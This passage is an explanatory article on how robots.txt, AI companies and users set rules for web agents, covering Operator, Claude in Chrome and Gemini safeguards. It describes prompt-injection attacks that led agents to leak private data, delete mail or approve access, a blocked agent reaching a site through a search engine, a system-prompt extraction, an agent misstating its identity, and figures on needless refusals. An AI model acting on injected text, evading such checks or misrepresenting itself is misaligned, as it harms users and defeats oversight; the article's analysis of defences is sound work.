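# Who decides which sites and actions an AI agent must treat as sensitive

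## Web agents, sensitive actions and robots.txt before 2025

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a user by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. People use them to compare prices, fill in applications, send messages and buy things. Some of these steps cost money or reveal private information, and some site owners (the people or organisations that run websites) do not want automated visitors at all. So someone has to decide which sites are sensitive, meaning the agent must avoid them or enter only under extra conditions, and which actions are sensitive, meaning the agent must refuse them or ask a person for approval. Three parties can decide: the AI company that makes and runs the agent, the user or the user's employer, and the site owner.

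Before 2025, only site owners had a common format for rules restricting agents. They used robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages automated visitors may or may not fetch. The format dates from 1994, and its inventor did not design it for anything like a web agent.

### How a web agent works

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight booking from Friday to Saturday. The agent works in a loop. Software gives the AI model a picture of the current page, its underlying text and structure, or both. The model picks one action, such as clicking "Manage booking" or typing a surname into a box. The software carries out that action in a browser and gives the model the resulting page. The loop repeats until the agent finishes, gives up or pauses for the traveller's input.

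Changing the flight might take twenty or thirty rounds, most of them spent scrolling and picking dates. In three others, the agent logs in to the traveller's account, opens a booking that displays a full name, date of birth and passport number, and pays a non-refundable change fee. Nothing in the loop distinguishes these steps from the rest, because pressing "Pay" and pressing "Next" are both clicks. For the agent to pause before "Pay" but not "Next", somebody has to add a rule.

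Where the browser runs also matters. A local agent works in the browser on the user's own device, while a cloud agent works in a browser on the AI company's servers. (The model usually runs on the company's servers in both cases.) A local agent can use any account the traveller is already logged in to, such as her airline, email or bank, so its mistakes can generally affect more of her life than a cloud agent's can. The airline's server receives the local agent's requests from her usual connection and what looks like her usual browser. A cloud agent starts with an empty browser, so the traveller has to log in again there. Its requests reach the airline from a data centre, which makes them far easier for the airline to spot and block.

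### Three meanings of "sensitive"

People who call a step sensitive may mean that it is risky for the user because it involves money, health or private data, as the change fee and the passport number do. They may also mean that the site owner does not want it. The airline pays for the servers that answer an agent's requests, earns little from advertisements that no human sees, and has to guard against programs that copy its fares or hold seats without buying them. "Sensitive" can also mean that the step harms a third party, as when someone uses an agent to post fake reviews, harass a stranger or pay with a stolen card.

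An action can be sensitive in one of these senses but not in another. The airline is glad to take a non-refundable fee, but that is the step the traveller most wants to check. An agent that loads ten thousand fare pages to find the cheapest Saturday flight does the traveller no harm but may be a nuisance to the airline. A user who sets out to hurt somebody will approve every confirmation prompt (a request for the user's approval before the agent takes a step), so a system that left all decisions to users would not protect the victim. Each party has much more reason to write rules about its own risks than about anyone else's.

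### Requests, blocks and prompt injection

A rule can be a request, which works only if the visitor chooses to follow it, or a block, which software under the rule-maker's control enforces. A website's terms of service are a request, while a password page or a server that refuses connections from a data centre is a block. An AI company's own rules can also take either form. The company can train or instruct the model to pause before payments, which depends on the model recognising a payment. Or it can write ordinary code that refuses to load any address on a list, regardless of the model's judgement.

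Instructions to the model are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page or file to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. The model reads the traveller's request and the page together and cannot reliably tell which words carry authority. For example, an advertisement on the airline's page could contain an order, in white letters on a white background, to send the passport number to an outside address. The traveller would not see it, but the agent would read it and might comply. A site with nothing valuable on it can therefore be dangerous if the agent is also logged in to a mailbox. For the same reason, a check in ordinary code outside the model offers better protection than another instruction to the model.

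### The robots.txt file

In 1994 Martijn Koster found that his website was being overwhelmed by crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, usually by following links, as search engines do to build their indexes. His remedy was a text file of directions for crawlers. According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, other webmasters contributed to the design, search engines adopted it, and it served as an informal standard for more than twenty years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *RFC 9309*. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reported that 94% of some 12 million sites had such a file in July 2025.

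The file is located at the site's address followed by /robots.txt and consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more user-agent lines, each holding a crawler's name or an asterisk, which stands for every crawler without a group of its own. The rules follow these lines. Each rule allows or disallows a path, the part of a web address after the site's name. A crawler compares the address it is about to fetch with every rule in its group and follows the longest one that matches. If an allow rule and a disallow rule tie, the allow rule applies. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the address.

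The traveller's airline might publish these five lines:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Allow: /booking/help/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to collect training data. ExampleBot in the table below stands for any crawler that the file does not name.

| Visitor | Address | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExampleBot | /flights/rome | none | open |
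| ExampleBot | /booking/change | Disallow: /booking/ | closed |
| ExampleBot | /booking/help/fees | Disallow: /booking/ (9 characters); Allow: /booking/help/ (14 characters) | open |
| GPTBot | /booking/help/fees | Disallow: / | closed |

The allow line does not apply to GPTBot, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. Site owners who overlook this can open pages to a crawler by accident. If the airline changed its last line to "Disallow: /blog/", meaning only to protect its blog, it would allow GPTBot to crawl all its booking pages.

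Koster and colleagues also specify what a crawler may do when it cannot get the file. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If a server error prevents the crawler from getting the file, it must treat the whole site as closed. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to reach them all.

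The robots.txt standard states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." A crawler picks its own name, and the protocol doesn't check that the name is true. Listing a path also reveals it, since anyone can open the file and see which directories the owner would rather keep private. For owners who need to control access, Koster and colleagues recommend a security measure such as HTTP authentication, in which the server demands credentials before it provides a page. An airline's login page offers similar protection, but it checks for the traveller's password, so an agent working in her account gets past it as easily as she does.

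### What the file cannot express

It is unclear whether the airline's five lines apply to the traveller's agent at all. The standard addresses crawlers, which it defines as automated clients, such as those used by search engines. Its example of an ordinary client is a browser, but a web agent is an automated client that operates a browser. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that the standard does not clearly cover fetches triggered by a user's query. AI companies later exempted some of these fetches from the file.

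If the agent follows robots.txt anyway, the rule against /booking/ keeps it from opening the page for changing a flight, and the task fails at the start. The airline may not want that, since a customer who changes her flight online does not telephone. It might want to let an agent open the booking and choose a new flight, but require the traveller's approval before payment. The format can't express this, because a rule consists of "allow" or "disallow" and a path. A rule can't refer to a button, a form, a sum of money or a person, and many clicks on a modern page change what is on the screen without opening a new address.

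An airline could use robots.txt to block only its payment page, such as /booking/pay. An agent that obeyed the file would fill in the booking and stop at the last step, without knowing that the traveller's approval would have been enough to continue. The airline also could not make an exception for agents sent by its own customers, because robots.txt distinguishes visitors only by the name of the program. In early 2026, several proposals tried to address these limits with permission files, in which a site would state what agents may do beyond fetching pages.

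Robots.txt covers only one of the three meanings of "sensitive", by letting site owners mark what is unwelcome to them. Koster wanted to protect a server, and the standard still gives inconvenience to "service owners" as its reason. The traveller's fee and passport number fall outside its purpose.

### Sites turn the file against AI crawlers

For most of its history, robots.txt depended on a bargain in which search engines copied pages and sent readers back, so both sides gained from cooperating. In September 2024, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the long-term design of the internet, held a workshop on AI crawling, where several participants said that AI training broke this bargain. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records that some saw AI as hostile to publishers because it could draw traffic away from their sites.

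By then many sites had already acted. In August 2023 OpenAI announced the names of two crawlers, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, which site owners could then put on the user-agent line of robots.txt. ChatGPT-User fetches pages while ChatGPT is answering someone.

Liu and colleagues measured how popular sites' robots.txt files treated 24 AI-related crawler names from October 2022 to October 2024. They started with the 51,605 sites that ranked among the 100,000 most popular in every month of that period, then kept the 40,455 whose robots.txt file appeared in every snapshot made over the period by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran Google's robots.txt parser on the files and counted a site as refusing an AI crawler only if its file named that crawler. Fewer than 2% of the sites shut out all crawlers with an asterisk rule. Liu and colleagues reasonably left those out, since such a rule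 isn't aimed at AI in particular.

The refusals surged after OpenAI's announcement and then grew slowly. Towards the end of the period, 12 to 14% of the 2,551 largest sites fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 to 10% of the rest. Sites most often restricted GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Refusals rose again, by a smaller amount, after August 2024, about when the European Union's AI Act entered into force. A draft code of practice under the Act required signatories to follow robots.txt. The timing suggests a link, but Liu and colleagues show only a correlation.

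Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence to their content, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Another 79 sites added a rule explicitly allowing GPTBot. A restriction that a publisher will lift for a licence fee is a bargaining position, so a disallow rule doesn't always mean that a site considers its content too sensitive for machines.

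The person whose work is on a site does not always control its robots.txt file. On small sites, the hosting company's defaults often determine the rules. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They then looked at more than 1,100 artists' websites. Over three quarters used one of eight hosting services, and among these only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on.

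#### Whether crawlers complied

To test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one whose robots.txt file barred all crawlers with an asterisk and one whose file barred AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the file, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, and the researchers could not establish why.

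In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also prompted AI assistants to visit their two test sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers traced the small apps that other developers offered in ChatGPT's app store to 23 separate crawlers. One fetched the file and followed it, while 20 never requested it. Two test sites are limited evidence about any single company. These 23 crawlers complied least as a group, and they are the most like web agents of any in the study because each fetched a page that a user had just asked for.

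Some site owners had stopped relying on robots.txt requests and blocked crawlers outright. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites twice, once under the name of an ordinary browser and once under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and compared the responses. At least 14% of the sites (1,433) blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of these also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so a count of robots.txt files misses most of the sites that block outright.

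Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and AI, and a site that blocks it disappears from Google's results. Google therefore offers a separate name, Google-Extended, that site owners can list in robots.txt, although no crawler uses that name. An owner who disallows it asks Google not to train AI on the site's pages and keeps the site's place in search. So even an owner with good blocking software still needs robots.txt for some purposes, and has to trust the company that reads it to honor the request.

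Nottingham and Krishnan report that the concern participants at the IAB's workshop noted most was that there was no way to monitor whether AI companies complied. Some thought crawlers' network addresses were increasingly being blocked mainly because of distrust. One participant remarked, "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". The participants still agreed to leave enforcement and the identification of crawlers out of the first round of standards work, which would focus on a common way to state preferences.

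### Where the blocking stands in 2026

Two years later, the share of sites that refuse AI crawlers by name seems to have changed little. Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, examined 11,100 popular landing pages in September 2026, and its *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that 12.7% name at least one AI crawler in a disallow rule. The page *robots.txt for AI crawlers* on specification.website gives 13.1% of 668,523 sites for the same month, but that figure appears to include sites that name a crawler in order to allow it. The samples and definitions differ too much from those of Liu and colleagues to establish a trend, but none of these counts suggests a sharp rise.

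Zyte's headline figure of "four in 10" deserves less confidence. It includes a further 27.2% of sites that supposedly shut out all crawlers with an asterisk rule. But the report behind the article, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), puts blanket disallow rules at 1.4%, close to what Liu and colleagues found. The 27.2% may include sites whose asterisk group closes only a few directories, as the airline's does.

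Blocking varies widely by industry. Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites name an AI crawler in a disallow rule, compared with 2 to 3% of sites in transport and logistics. HasData's *ai crawler block index*, also from a scraping vendor, shows a similar gap, with 56.4% of news publishers blocking AI crawlers and 10.3% of the 10,000 most popular sites doing so. Site owners also treat crawlers differently. For every site that explicitly allows GPTBot, Zyte counted five that disallow it. The ratio was seventeen to one for Bytespider, about three to one for ChatGPT-User, and two to one for OpenAI's search crawler. The most likely explanation is that owners are more willing to allow crawlers that may send readers to their sites than crawlers that only collect content.

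On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a way for site owners to state a preference about AI training without naming each crawler from a growing list (Rijo 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). The site owner writes `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name, and the rules below it state the preference for any company's crawler. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the draft specification. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to do so early that year. Anthropic has begun work without giving a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" alongside its existing controls. Google will treat the new line as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site's file mentions Google-Extended separately (Schwartz 2026,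 *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*).

The syntax dates from 1994, but the user-agent line now names a purpose instead of a crawler. This stretches the standard. Only eight days before the announcement, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) had reported Google's explanation that robots.txt covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. The new line still does not cover web agents. An airline that adopts it states a preference about training data, but not about an agent that logs in and pays a change fee.

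Google soon used the line itself. *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company added a group to google.com's robots.txt that begins with the training token and then names 41 AI crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Most of the pages in that group were already closed to every crawler, so the practical effect is to block the 41 from Google Maps. Google-Extended, the company's own control for AI training, is in the default group, where the Maps pages remain open.

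## 2025: AI companies write the first lists

Site owners could use robots.txt to turn crawlers away, but not to make an agent stop before a payment. AI companies wrote their own rules for such actions when they began to offer web agents to the public. OpenAI released Operator, a cloud agent, on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published the same day, explains how the company chose what Operator would refuse to do and when it would ask the user.

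### How OpenAI drew up Operator's rules

OpenAI's staff distinguished the user's task, such as buying new shoes, from the actions needed to complete it, such as searching, opening the checkout page and paying. They graded both by how much harm could result, to the user or anyone else, and how hard it would be to undo. Buying the wrong shoes would be a nuisance, so Operator only had to ask before completing a purchase. Trading stocks seemed too risky even with the user's confirmation, so OpenAI barred Operator from helping with it.

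OpenAI's legal, security and policy teams gave feedback, and outside testers in twenty countries tried to get around the safeguards. The company does not mention consulting any site owners. It sorted the dangers by origin: harmful user requests, model mistakes and hostile websites. These categories cover risks to users and third parties, but they include websites only as possible attackers and leave out, for example, an airline that doesn't want automated visitors.

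OpenAI enforced the policy partly through software outside the model, which stopped Operator from opening websites that could enable activities forbidden by OpenAI's usage policies. Such a block has to cover every route to the site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred an open-source agent from navigating directly to a site, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

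OpenAI also trained the model to refuse certain tasks. Operator refused 97% of requests in a test of harmful tasks such as buying illicit goods, and 94% in a test of legal but high-stakes ones such as banking transactions. This caution also led to more needless refusals. In OpenAI's standard test for them, Operator handled 55% of cases correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

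Operator showed a confirmation prompt for steps that were risky but permitted. When asked to email a request for a password reset, it drafted the message and then asked whether to send it. The detailed rule became public only because Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extracted Operator's system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reported that the model had to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages. It was told not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. An agent following this rule would ask before clicking the airline's "Pay" button but not before picking Saturday on the calendar.

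OpenAI thought a mistake could do more damage than usual on some sites, such as email services. On those sites, Operator worked in "watch mode", which paused the task whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode could not detect whether a user looking at the screen was reading it.

### How well Operator's safeguards worked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, and the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

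A missing confirmation prompt does harm only if the model has also made a mistake. If the two were independent, an error rate of 13% and a missed-prompt rate of 8% would leave about 1% of tasks with an error that nobody had a chance to stop. But they may well be related, since a model that misreads a page can get an order wrong and fail to classify the action as an order.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time, so OpenAI must have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. But SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on a rival agent, warned that computer users eventually succumb to automation bias and stop paying attention to prompts. None of OpenAI's figures measures how often people approve a step they should have refused.

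OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. With no safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 62% of them. Warnings in the model's instructions reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model, which had further training, was 23%. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the remaining cases truly worrying.

That case was caught by a separate monitor, a second model that checks the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a possible injection. In a test of 77 attempts, the monitor missed one. It raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occurred at random, they would interrupt roughly one in ten tasks of thirty screens.

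These are good results against attacks that OpenAI already knew about, but new attacks are harder to detect. OpenAI reports that after testers found new methods in one session, the monitor's detection rate was 79%, and engineers needed a day to raise it to 99%. That is a quick repair, but until it was finished, about one attack in five would have got past the monitor.

### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

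In May 2025 OpenAI gave Operator a newer model, o3. OpenAI reported that it asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that called for it, and in every financial transaction in the test. In July the company combined Operator's browser with a research tool and access to the user's files in a product called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new agent with both versions of Operator:

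| Test of the model | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before a risky action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

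The new agent did worse than its immediate predecessor on four of the five tests. The differences in the first row are too small to matter, especially as both versions of Operator score lower here than in their own reports, which suggests that the test had changed. OpenAI also considers 91% an underestimate. The agent was far more reliable on the most serious steps. In the test, it asked before every financial transaction, every change to file permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Its results were weak on data theft. It did not resist in a third of the cases where an attacker told it to fetch private information.

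The injection figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and other safeguards around it. Among those safeguards, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so attackers couldn't extract it, and limited what the agent could download through its command line. It applied watch mode to bank accounts as well as email, so users could let the agent into their bank accounts while they watched, but it had trained the model to refuse transfers. The company said it might revisit several of these limits.

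In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in local agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes a warning shown to users in agent mode that attackers might still break the safeguards and act as them on logged-in sites. Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times".

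In a later update, OpenAI also built an automated attacker, used it to find injections that worked, and trained a new model against such attacks, according to Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app. Atlas's ban on downloads did not carry over to the desktop app's browser, where the agent can start downloads itself and "may ask before saving a file", according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

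Two months later, OpenAI again let ChatGPT act in the user's own browser. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since 15 October 2026, ChatGPT's Chrome extension has been able to act in tabs the user already has open, where she is typically signed in.

### Anthropic blocks financial sites, then opens them

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of its browser agent, a Chrome extension now called Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says the company blocked the agent from categories of site including financial services, adult content and pirated content. On other sites, the agent asked the user before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* and SiliconANGLE reported the block on financial sites at the time.

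Anthropic has since removed its block on financial sites. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the company's current help page, still lists adult and pirated sites as blocked, but says that Claude "asks for permission before accessing financial sites". A bank whose site was off limits to the agent in 2025 now depends on its customers to refuse permission. On the page, Anthropic doesn't explain the change or mention banks having any part in the decision.

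The rule on purchases, by contrast, became stricter. In the pilot, Claude could buy things if the user agreed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now prohibits purchases whatever the user's settings, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Claude may therefore enter a bank's site but not buy a train ticket. The safety page and the permissions guide are also inconsistent in places. The safety page prohibits "inputting sensitive data", but the guide allows it with the user's explicit approval, while banning the handling of "sensitive credit card or ID data". A traveller who wants Claude to type in her passport number would struggle to tell which rule applies.

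Anthropic writes that "it's unlikely that we've captured all sites in these categories" and asks readers to report any that are missing.

For the pilot, Anthropic tested 123 injections based on 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that succeeded without them, an attacker's email, disguised as a notice from the user's employer, contained a request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode where the agent asked for little approval, so a user who checked each step would have had some further protection. In a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and instructions in a tab's title, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

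Anthropic now reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in its current configuration. This must reflect real progress, but nobody can compare the rate directly with the earlier figure, because the newer test combines "known effective attack techniques" and the company does not say how many attempts it made. A low rate also matters less to an attacker who can put the same text on thousands of pages at almost no cost.

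As the success rate fell, Anthropic automated more of the checking. In the newer version of the extension's side panel, Claude does not ask about each step by default. One classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into categories, checks what Claude reads for injections, and another checks every action before it runs. The user sees a prompt only when a check flags a risk or the action is on a fixed list of actions, such as granting another program access to an account.

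### Google's reviewing model and site limits

Google published the security design for its Gemini-based Chrome agent in December 2025, before the agent's wide release. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that any model that reads web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection. Google therefore uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the first model's decisions without reading the pages.

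Suppose the traveller has asked Gemini to move her flight, and the airline's page contains white text with an instruction to send her passport number elsewhere. The first model, called the planner, reads the page and may propose sending the number. Before Chrome acts, the critic compares a description of the proposed action with the traveller's request. Sending her passport number elsewhere doesn't help move her flight, so the critic rejects the action. The planner then has to find another way, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to her.

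The critic never receives the white text, so the text can't influence it directly. But the critic also has less information than the planner, so it is much better at catching a change of goal than a poor choice in pursuit of the right goal. If the planner picked an expensive Saturday fare when a cheap one was available, the action would still look like part of moving a flight.

Google's other main safeguard limits where the agent can go. Browsers have long kept websites apart so that a page from one site can't read a user's mail on another, but an agent that works across tabs can carry information between sites. Meng and colleagues describe a real case in which text on the software site GitHub contained instructions for Operator to copy the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker.

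To prevent this, Google's design gives each task two sets of origins. An origin is roughly one website's address. The agent may read from the first set, and may read, click and type in the second. For the flight change, the airline would belong in the second set, a weather site might be in the first, and the traveller's bank would be in neither. A gating function that is not exposed to web content decides whether to add a site. The design also hides advertisements and other embedded material from the model if they come from unrelated origins. If the model makes up an address, a fixed check allows it only if it is a known public one, since a made-up address could hide private data. Chrome's first version, however, tracked only the sites where the agent could act and did not yet have the separate limit on reading.

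Chrome uses confirmation prompts in addition to the critic and the site limits. It compares each address with a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and asks the user before the agent enters one. This check is ordinary code, so it works every time for the sites on the list. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Google's *The new era of browsing*, which announced the finished feature under the name auto browse, also promises a pause for purchases and social media posts.

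Parker offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through these defences and describes automated tests that continually attack the agent, but doesn't say how often the attacks succeed. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", which is also a description of the design. Google explains its design more fully than OpenAI or Anthropic but provides less evidence of how well it works.

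### What the agents block and ask about in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company's current cloud agent asks for permission before it visits each new site, unless the user changes that setting. Payments and bookings on the site need a separate confirmation. When the agent reaches a login page, a review model checks the page for signs of fraud before the user enters a password, which the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists the steps that need confirmation and adds that instructions from a website can't authorise any of them. Google's rules are in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

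| Agent | Blocks or refuses | Asks first, or hands the step to the user | Allows without a further prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic | Adult and pirated sites; purchases; new accounts; permanent deletions; financial trades | Entering financial sites; downloading files; entering sensitive information; granting authorisations | Other steps that pass the automatic check, in the newer side panel |
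| ChatGPT's cloud browser, from OpenAI | Some actions, with no published list | Each new site; logins; payments, bookings and other commitments that are hard to reverse | Reading, clicking and filling in forms on an approved site |
| ChatGPT's desktop app, from OpenAI | No published list | Each new site; sharing personal information; purchases; deletions; changes to account permissions; messages | Searching and editing on an approved site |
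| Gemini in Chrome, from Google | Tasks that may break Google's prohibited use policy; sites unrelated to the task | User takes over: final payment, accepting terms, creating an account. Gemini asks: starting a task, messages, web forms, changes to data, calendar events, sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, use of saved passwords | Choosing sites, comparing products, adding items to a cart |

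The three companies have different rules for paying the traveller's change fee, and the airline has no say in any of them. Claude would have to leave the payment to her. ChatGPT would ask her in the conversation and then pay, and Gemini would give her control of the tab so that she could make the final click herself.

The companies revise their lists with little notice. An earlier version of Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* did not list a confirmation before "starting a task". OpenAI's cloud browser could not log in to websites at launch and now can.

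### Independent tests

The figures so far come from the companies that sell the agents. Outsiders have tested less, and mostly smaller parts of the system, but their results are a useful check on the companies' figures.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, describes how researchers used Atlas's agent mode to steal data from one website through another, the kind of theft that Google's site limits are meant to stop. The researchers found the conditions for the same attack in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's browser, Comet, but did not demonstrate a complete theft in those three. A complete theft would also require an injection that fooled the model. They reported their findings to the companies.

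*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports the worst results. Its experiments tested whether instructions placed in web pages could get an agent to approve access that its task had never mentioned. The agent was browser-use, an open-source program, running on either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In all 53 runs where the task was only to read something, the agent clicked through a consent screen and granted access. In all 20 runs where the user had asked it to set something up, the page got the agent to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data.

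Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs, compared with Anthropic's figure of less than 0.08%. Both figures can be right, because the experiments left out the companies' monitors and confirmation rules, and Haiku is a smaller model than Opus. Anthropic's extension must ask the user before granting any authorisation, which is the step that the attack exploits. The experiments show that the model's own training gave no protection against this attack, so a user of the companies' products depends on the software around the model for protection.

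Another test concerned harm to third parties, in this case researchers who pay people to fill in surveys and get worthless data if agents answer instead. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* gave surveys to the browser agents of Anthropic, Google and Perplexity with their default settings. Agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds, one explaining that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. Some got around restrictions. When asked, Claude identified itself correctly in 33 of 35 answers, but once it called itself ChatGPT and once it denied that a language model was involved. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's published list mentions surveys, so the refusals probably came from the models' general training, which a site owner can't inspect or rely on.

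Not every company requires confirmation prompts. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, Perplexity's Comet browser had no approval steps like ChatGPT agent's and continued on its own once a task began. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection but no safety results for Comet. A user who switched from ChatGPT agent to Comet would have lost most of her confirmation prompts, perhaps without noticing.

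### For and against leaving the lists to companies

AI companies know things about these risks that users and site owners don't. Few travellers would think to check a browser tab's title for malicious instructions. A company that finds such an attack can update its monitor for everyone within a day, and its defaults protect people who have never heard of prompt injection. It can also enforce its rules, which an airline can't do with a robots.txt file. Google, for instance, can stop Chrome from loading a page. And only the company's software has access to both the user's request and the agent's next step, so only it can check whether they match.

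Much of what is on the lists is secret. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users that some websites might be unavailable "for safety, security, or compliance reasons", without naming any. OpenAI withheld its testers' methods from the ChatGPT agent report so as not to help attackers, which is a fair reason to keep some details private. That reason is weaker for lists of sites, because a bank's customers already know that it is a bank, and an attacker gains little from learning that the agent will ask before opening its page.

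Secrecy makes errors harder to find. A category such as "financial sites" has no clear boundary, so it might include a newspaper's money pages and miss a small credit union. Anthropic invites reports of sites that its categories have missed, but its help page doesn't describe a way for owners to dispute a site's inclusion. On one page, OpenAI tells site owners how to let its cloud browser through their defences, but not how to have a step on their site treated as sensitive. An airline may know that changing a certain type of ticket cancels the return flight, but it can't give the agent a rule about this.

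Companies also have a commercial reason to loosen the rules, because every prompt makes an agent slower and less impressive. So far they have both loosened and tightened them. Anthropic opened financial sites to its agent but blocked purchases, and OpenAI dropped the ban on downloads while Google added a prompt at the start of each task. Companies could also favour their partners, which would be harder to see. Google decides when Chrome's agent must stop at a checkout, and it also promotes its own standard for purchases by agents, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and others. Nothing in Google's published rules gives these partners easier treatment. But Google's posts name only categories of sensitive site, so a rival shop that suspected favouritism would have to test the agent on its own pages and its competitors'.

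## 2025 to 2026: users and administrators set their own rules

An AI company's list applies the same rules to all its customers, who may want different things. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would get in the way of a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it would not satisfy one who never wants an agent to send her passport number. So AI companies also let users set some rules, and give employers controls that override an employee's choices.

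### Permissions for individual users

Anthropic offers three modes in Claude in Chrome. Under "Manually approve", Claude pauses before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. Under "Automatically approve", software screens each action, and Claude pauses only if the software flags it. Under "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and nothing screens its actions.

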